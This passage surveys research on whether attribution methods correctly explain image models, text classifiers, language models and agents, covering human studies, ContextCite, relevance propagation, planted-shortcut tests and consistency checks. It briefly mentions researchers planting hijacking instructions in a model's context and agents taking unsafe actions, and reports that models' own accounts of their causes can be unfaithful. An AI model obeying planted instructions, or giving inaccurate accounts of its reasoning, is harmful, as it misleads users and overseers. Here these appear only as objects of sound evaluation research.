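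Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, showed 62 people the pixels of a face that an explainer ranked highest and asked whether the face was happy or angry. People were most accurate with Guided Backpropagation, but no explainer clearly gave the model the highest accuracy on the same pixels. The task measures how easily a person can read the pixels shown. Guided Backpropagation tends to bring out edges, which make a smile easy to recognise whether or not the network used them.

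Confounding may explain much of the difference between these results and those of Baer and colleagues. The earlier studies compared different explainers, which differ in appearance as well as correctness. Grad-CAM produces smooth patches, Guided Backpropagation fine lines and LIME cut-out segments. If greater correctness raised people's accuracy by 8 points, but the more correct explainer's speckled heatmaps lowered it by 8 points, a comparison would show no effect of correctness. Colin and colleagues found signs of this in the husky task, where simpler heatmaps were more useful. The explainers may also have differed too little in correctness for an effect to show.

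The tasks also differed. Someone looking at a photograph can find the dog even if the heatmap misses it, but in Baer and colleagues' task the heatmap was the only practical way to find the right part of the curve. Their result is good evidence that correctness matters when people can get the information they need only from the explanation, but weaker evidence about photographs, where people can use their own knowledge.

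### How much correctness is enough

In Baer and colleagues' task, 70 per cent was too low, and nobody yet knows whether 85 per cent is enough. These percentages don't carry over to other measures, such as the share of attribution that falls on a planted artefact. A single threshold probably won't suit every use either. Even a perfectly computed SHAP value can be useless to an applicant who needs to know whether to raise or lower a feature. But a developer deciding whether to check for a watermark may need only a rough heatmap.

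A follow-up experiment should test several levels between 70 and 100 per cent with larger groups. Given the spread that Baer and colleagues observed, it would need about 125 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 6.6 points with the test they used. It should also include a group with no heatmap, because nobody can tell from the existing data whether a 70 per cent correct heatmap is better or worse than none. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps unrelated to the model lowered people's performance slightly in two tasks and raised it slightly in the third.

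The most important missing experiment would vary the correctness of the model and of the explanation separately, as Baer and colleagues also propose. Their simulated AI was always right, so a correct explanation of the AI was also a correct explanation of the task. Explainers matter most when a model is wrong or relies on something it shouldn't. Researchers could train some models on the real signal and others on a planted artefact, then show people heatmaps of equal visual quality that highlight either what the model uses or what it ought to use. Participants would predict the model's decisions and say whether raising or lowering a feature would change them, and some could query the model instead of seeing a heatmap. This would test whether people notice a faulty model when a correct explanation reveals the fault, and whether a heatmap helps them more than a few queries.

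## Whether the tests work on large language models

Most of the tests so far check explanations of a single prediction, such as a class label or a price. A large language model writes text one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. If a model recommends a drug, we may want to explain the drug's name, the whole recommendation, or an action that followed, such as sending a prescription. Each of these can have a different explanation, so we have to choose which one to explain before testing whether an explainer is correct.

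### What there is to explain

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Many explainers avoid this problem by storing one response y and measuring how changes to the prompt x affect its log-probability:

F(x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum of log-probabilities can cover the whole response or only part of it, and the choice can reverse the ranking of passages. Suppose hiding passage A affects only the answer word, cutting its probability from 0.9 to 0.1 and so lowering its log-probability by 2.2. Hiding passage B has no effect on the answer word but lowers the log-probability of each of 200 reasoning words by 0.05, or 10 in total. Summing over the whole response ranks passage B above passage A, even though only passage A affects the answer.

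Written reasoning causes another problem. If the stored reasoning already contains "the director was born in Oslo", the model can copy the answer from there even after we hide the document that supplied it. The document then gets a score near zero, although the model could not have answered without it. Regenerating the reasoning after each change would reveal the dependence, but it takes more compute and brings back the randomness.

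Prompts can also contain thousands of interacting tokens, too many to test in every combination, so researchers often score sentences or passages instead of individual tokens. *Attributing Response to Context*, a 2025 study of how models use retrieved documents, works with sentences because question-answering datasets have correct labels only for sentences.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, distinguish the sources that caused a model to generate a statement from those that support it. If a model misreads a passage and writes something false, nothing in the context supports the statement, but a correct explanation should still identify the misread passage. Citations that a model has learned to add to its answers are usually meant to identify supporting sources.

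### Explaining by leaving out parts of the context

ContextCite adapts the approach of LIME to generated text:

1. Split the context into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Choose random subsets of the sources. Each subset is a list v of zeros and ones, where 1 means that the source stays.
3. Run the model on each shortened context and record the probability p(v) of the original response.
4. Convert each probability to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
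5. Fit a linear model with weights w to the logits, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The weights are the scores.

The penalty saves a lot of computation because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 shortened contexts were enough to score 98 sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same procedure to single tokens.

A linear model can't represent every way sources combine. Suppose the probability of a response is 0.9 with sentences A and B, 0.5 with either alone and 0.1 with neither. The logits are 2.2, 0, 0 and −2.2, and a weight of 2.2 for each sentence fits them exactly. Now suppose either sentence is enough, so the probability is 0.9 with one or both and 0.1 with neither. Without the penalty, the best weights are still 2.2 each. A reader can't tell from these scores whether the sentences add to each other or duplicate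 each other.

### Explaining by propagating relevance

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation needs only one run of the model and one pass back through it:

1. Start with the model's output as the total relevance.
2. At each layer, divide the relevance of every neuron among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed.
3. Repeat until the relevance reaches the input tokens, keeping the total the same at every layer.

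For the toy model 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 3, 5), the relevance scores match the inputs' contributions of 2, 3 and 0. Relevance is harder to assign in transformers because their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input. AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, gives each factor half of the relevance, while CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and gives all of it to the other factor.

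*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the equal split's scores depend on how a program groups its multiplications. For example, the function x₁x₂x₃ returns 24 at (2, 3, 4). If a program computes it as (x₁x₂)x₃, x₃ gets half of the relevance and the scores are (6, 6, 12). If a program computes it as x₁(x₂x₃), the scores are (12, 6, 6). The different scores violate implementation invariance, because both programs compute the same function.

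You and colleagues also compared both versions of relevance propagation with leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of removing one token at a time. For the language model BERT on film review sentences, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. The lower correlation doesn't prove that AttnLRP is less correct, because leave-one-out misses features that can substitute for each other. When the researchers removed many words in order of importance, AttnLRP separated important from unimportant words slightly better than leave-one-out (0.83 against 0.78). On longer reviews, both versions did about twice as well as leave-one-out.

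*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model twice, once on the original prompt and once with the chosen tokens masked. It then works backwards through the network using the slope between the two runs instead of the gradient at the original input. The function min(x, 1) has a gradient of zero at x = 2, but its output rises by 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, so the slope is 0.5 and the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The scores always add up to the measured change in the response's log-probability. But DeltaTrace also splits products equally, so with a reference input of zeros it gives the same two conflicting answers for x₁x₂x₃.

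### Tests with planted words and inserted sentences

Researchers applied tests with planted features to text before the current generation of models. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues added artificial words to three collections of film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, a single word determined the label. In another, a word affected the label only if a second word was present, and in the third, the order of two words determined the label. Models trained on these data were almost 100 per cent accurate on new examples with the shortcut, while models trained on the original data scored 50 per cent, so the models trained with the shortcut must have used the planted words.

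The researchers measured what share of the planted words appeared at the top of each explainer's ranking. Results depended heavily on how the explainer reduced the gradient for each word to one score. A column in a table does not need this step, but a language model represents each word by a long list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list. If the gradient is (3, −3), its average is 0 but its length as a vector is 4.2. For BERT, using the length found at least 99 per cent of the planted words in seven of nine tests, and 87 per cent in the worst. Using the average found only 34 to 46 per cent. The length worked much less well for an older type of network.

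Current tests hide sentences in long prompts. In the tasks that Liang and colleagues used, a prompt contains invented keys and values among distracting text, and the model has to report the values for a given key. It can't know an invented value from its training, so a correct response shows that it used the inserted sentence. With two values to find, the tokens that DeltaTrace ranked in the top 10 per cent covered 78 per cent of the inserted evidence. Coverage fell to 57 per cent with four values and 25 per cent with eight. FlashTrace, an earlier method that traces importance through generated text, covered 53, 49 and 20 per cent. The 10 per cent limit may explain part of the fall, since eight sentences take up more of the prompt than two.

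The correct explanation is less certain for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. People marked the facts needed for each answer, but a model may have learned the answer in training or need only one of those facts. For each explainer, the table shows how often it ranked all the marked facts highly and its score on a deletion test, where lower is better.

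| Explainer | All marked facts found, % | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 87.5 | 0.155 |
| DeltaTrace | 85.4 | 0.028 |
| Information Flow Routes | 85.4 | 0.075 |
| FlashTrace | 75.0 | 0.033 |
| Context Length Probing | 64.6 | 0.101 |

Of seven explainers, AttnLRP was the best at finding the marked facts and the worst on the deletion test. Its lead over DeltaTrace in finding facts amounts to one question out of 48, but the small sample doesn't explain its poor deletion score. AttnLRP may find what a person would consider evidence and miss what the model used. The deletion test may also favour DeltaTrace, because both replace hidden tokens with the same end-of-text marker. Earlier tests on images favoured explainers that used the same replacement values as the test.

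Two further tests use known sources and give high scores, but both are fairly easy. *ConSens* (2025) measures how much an answer depends on its context. When researchers removed one of three retrieved documents at a time, removing the one the question was based on gave the lowest score in 89 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in a context to hijack the model's response, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95 per cent of the time. Such an instruction is easy to find because it overrides everything else, like a large watermark in an image. The main evaluation of ContextCite uses removal tests on news summaries and two sets of questions.

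### Images, reasoning and agents

Explanations of reasoning about images still rely heavily on removal tests. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, introduced VTRACE to follow the influence of image patches through written reasoning. It first estimates how much each token directly influences every later token and stores the results in a matrix W. It then adds up all the direct and indirect paths:

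R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + …

where γ determines how much longer paths count. Suppose an image patch has a direct influence of 0.1 on the answer, and also influences ten reasoning words by 0.3 each, which in turn each influence the answer by 0.3. With γ = 1, each indirect path adds 0.09, so the total is 1.0 instead of 0.1. In one of the researchers' examples, an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct influence and second after adding up all paths.

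The cap looks like the right evidence to a person, which shows only that the explanation is plausible. The main results come from insertion and deletion tests on six collections of visual questions. When VTRACE ranked image and text tokens together, its average insertion score was 7.1 per cent higher than the best earlier results and its deletion score was 18 per cent lower. Without the indirect paths, its insertion score fell from 0.61 to 0.47, so following the reasoning helped on these tests. But the tests keep the written reasoning fixed, so anything the model wrote about a patch stays in its input after the patch is removed.

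An agent is a language model that acts in several steps, for example by reading files and calling other programs. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 1,351 records of agents at work and marked one step in each as the main cause of a later action. They tested two explainers. Leave-one-out removes each earlier step in turn and measures how much less likely the action becomes. The incremental method adds the steps in their original order and measures how much each one raises the action's probability. The table shows the percentage of records in which each explainer ranked the marked step first.

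| Behaviour to explain | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Action that advanced the user's task | 62.1 | 37.2 |
| Unsafe action | 34.1 | 54.1 |
| Refusal | 15.4 | 69.7 |
| All | 36.9 | 53.7 |

The two methods correspond to different parts of the Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over every order in which features can be added. The incremental method uses only the original order, and leave-one-out measures each step's effect when that step is added last. If a harmful instruction appears twice, leave-one-out may give both copies a score of zero, while the incremental method assigns the effect to the first.

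The distance between the marked step and the action also made a large difference. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out found the marked step 85 per cent of the time when it came immediately before the action, but only 37 per cent of the time when other steps came between them. One likely reason is that later steps repeat information from the removed one.

These records provide an independent answer to check explanations against, but a weaker one than a planted answer. A language model helped choose and check the labels, people reviewed them, and the researchers acknowledge that some records allow other plausible explanations. A mismatch between an explanation and a label may therefore be due to an error in the label.

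### Tests of consistency

Rewording a prompt or moving a passage should leave an explanation essentially the same if the answer stays the same. Language models have no guarantee of this kind of invariance, so a test has to check each answer first. Let T be the change to the prompt and let e′ be the new explanation with its scores matched back to the original sentences. The test then computes

consistency = average of s[e(x), e′(T(x))], over cases where x and T(x) get the same answer

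where s measures similarity. With long responses, someone also has to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same.

The number of discarded cases can be substantial. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a language model to label work tasks as exposed to automation or not. Three rewordings of the instructions, tested on 1,000 tasks, changed between 11 and 16 per cent of the labels. When a label changes, a correct explanation may have to change too. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) measures the share of paraphrases that produce the most common answer, and has the model always choose the most probable token so that random sampling can't affect the result. The same measure could identify suitable cases for testing explanations.

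Paraphrasing also makes token scores hard to compare. If "the drug is unsafe for children" becomes "children should not take this medicine", few tokens correspond, although the two sentences can still have similar total scores.

Changing the order of passages requires the same check. *BERAG* (2026) placed the document containing the answer at different positions for the same 256 questions about images. A recent model still strongly favoured documents among the first four. A system that combined documents without regard to their order performed equally well wherever the document was. Reordering is an exact symmetry of that system, so if it changed the scores an explainer gave the documents, the explainer would be at fault.

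Adding irrelevant text can also change a model's answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues improved a model's answers by giving it only the most relevant sentences, which suggests that the rest had been distracting it. In a consistency test, an irrelevant passage should get a score near zero and the other passages should keep their ranking. Checking only whether the answer changes may not be enough. If the extra passage lowers the answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.6, the model has responded to it, and a correct explanation may reflect that.

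With repeated sampling, we need to separate variation in the explainer from variation in the model's response. If we keep the response fixed and run the explainer again, any difference comes from the explainer. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) reduce this variation when estimating Shapley values for retrieved documents by averaging many estimates from the same set of model runs. If we instead sample a new response, the model may reach the same answer by different reasoning, so the explanation may rightly change.

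### The model's own account

A language model can also simply tell us which inputs mattered. Its statement is an explanation like any other, and we can test it by changing an input:

1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Add a possible influence, such as a note that an expert prefers answer B, and ask again.
3. Keep the cases where the answer changes to B.
4. Count how often the model mentions the note when it explains its answer.

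Random sampling complicates the count because an answer can change between attempts even without the note. Suppose 30 of 100 answers change to B when the note is added, but 5 of those would have changed anyway. If the model's explanations mention the note in 10 of the 30 cases, they mention it for between 5 and 10 of the 25 changes that the note caused, or 20 to 40 per cent. The test also needs cases where the note has no effect, because otherwise explanations that mention every input would get a perfect score.

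Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, ran a version of this test on conversations that ended in unsafe replies. They replaced individual user messages with neutral text, let the assistant reply again, and marked a message as evidence if the conversation became clearly less unsafe. They compared these results with the messages that the model itself identified as responsible. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of evidence messages it finds with the share of its choices that are correct, was 35.6. An explainer they trained to find such messages scored 63.6.

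The trained explainer had an advantage because it had learned from labels of the same kind. A fairer comparison is with a second language model, which scored 39.5 when judging the conversation from outside. When each had to pick the single most important message, the outside judge was right 83 per cent of the time and the model itself 59 per cent. The model's account was no better than the outside judge's, so this experiment gave no sign that the model had useful access to the causes of its own reply. Randl and colleagues, citing work from 2025, also warn that attributions written by a model aren't necessarily faithful.

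The labels can also miss messages that back each other up, because the researchers replaced only one message at a time. A model that correctly named two such messages would lose points.

### Better engineering or a different unit

One reading of this evidence is that the older tests still work and explainers mainly need better engineering. Tests that once planted words now insert sentences, and both kinds distinguish good explainers from bad ones. DeltaTrace did better than FlashTrace at finding inserted evidence and on most deletion tests, while VTRACE improved by following paths through the reasoning. Explainers also need less computation than before. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model runs can approximate every leave-one-out score at once.

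The other reading is that a score for each token is the wrong kind of explanation for these models. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that scores don't reveal a model's logic or interactions between inputs. In their test with ordered words, an explainer can highlight both words perfectly without showing that their order matters. Paraphrases keep the meaning but change the tokens, and an agent's action may depend on a sequence of steps. Scoring whole sentences solves the paraphrase problem, but the earlier example with sentences A and B shows that it still misses interactions.

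Existing results don't settle the matter because a poor score may come from a rough calculation or from the form of the explanation. An experiment could separate the two by using contexts short enough for exact calculation. Eight sentences have only 256 subsets, so researchers could run a model several times on each one, generating new reasoning every time. The sentences would contain invented facts, and the way the answer depends on them would vary. In some contexts one sentence would be enough, in others either of two would be enough, and in others the answer would require combining two sentences or using their order.

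Researchers could then find the sentence scores that best predict the model's answers and compare them with explanations that also include pairs of sentences. In the example where either A or B is enough, even the best separate scores leave a third of the variation in the logits unexplained. If such losses are rare and current explainers fall well short of the best possible scores, the explainers need better engineering. If even the best possible scores predict poorly, calculating them faster or more precisely won't help, and explanations will have to describe combinations of inputs. Repeating the experiment with individual words, and with paraphrases that leave the answer unchanged, would show whether scoring words loses information that scoring sentences preserves.
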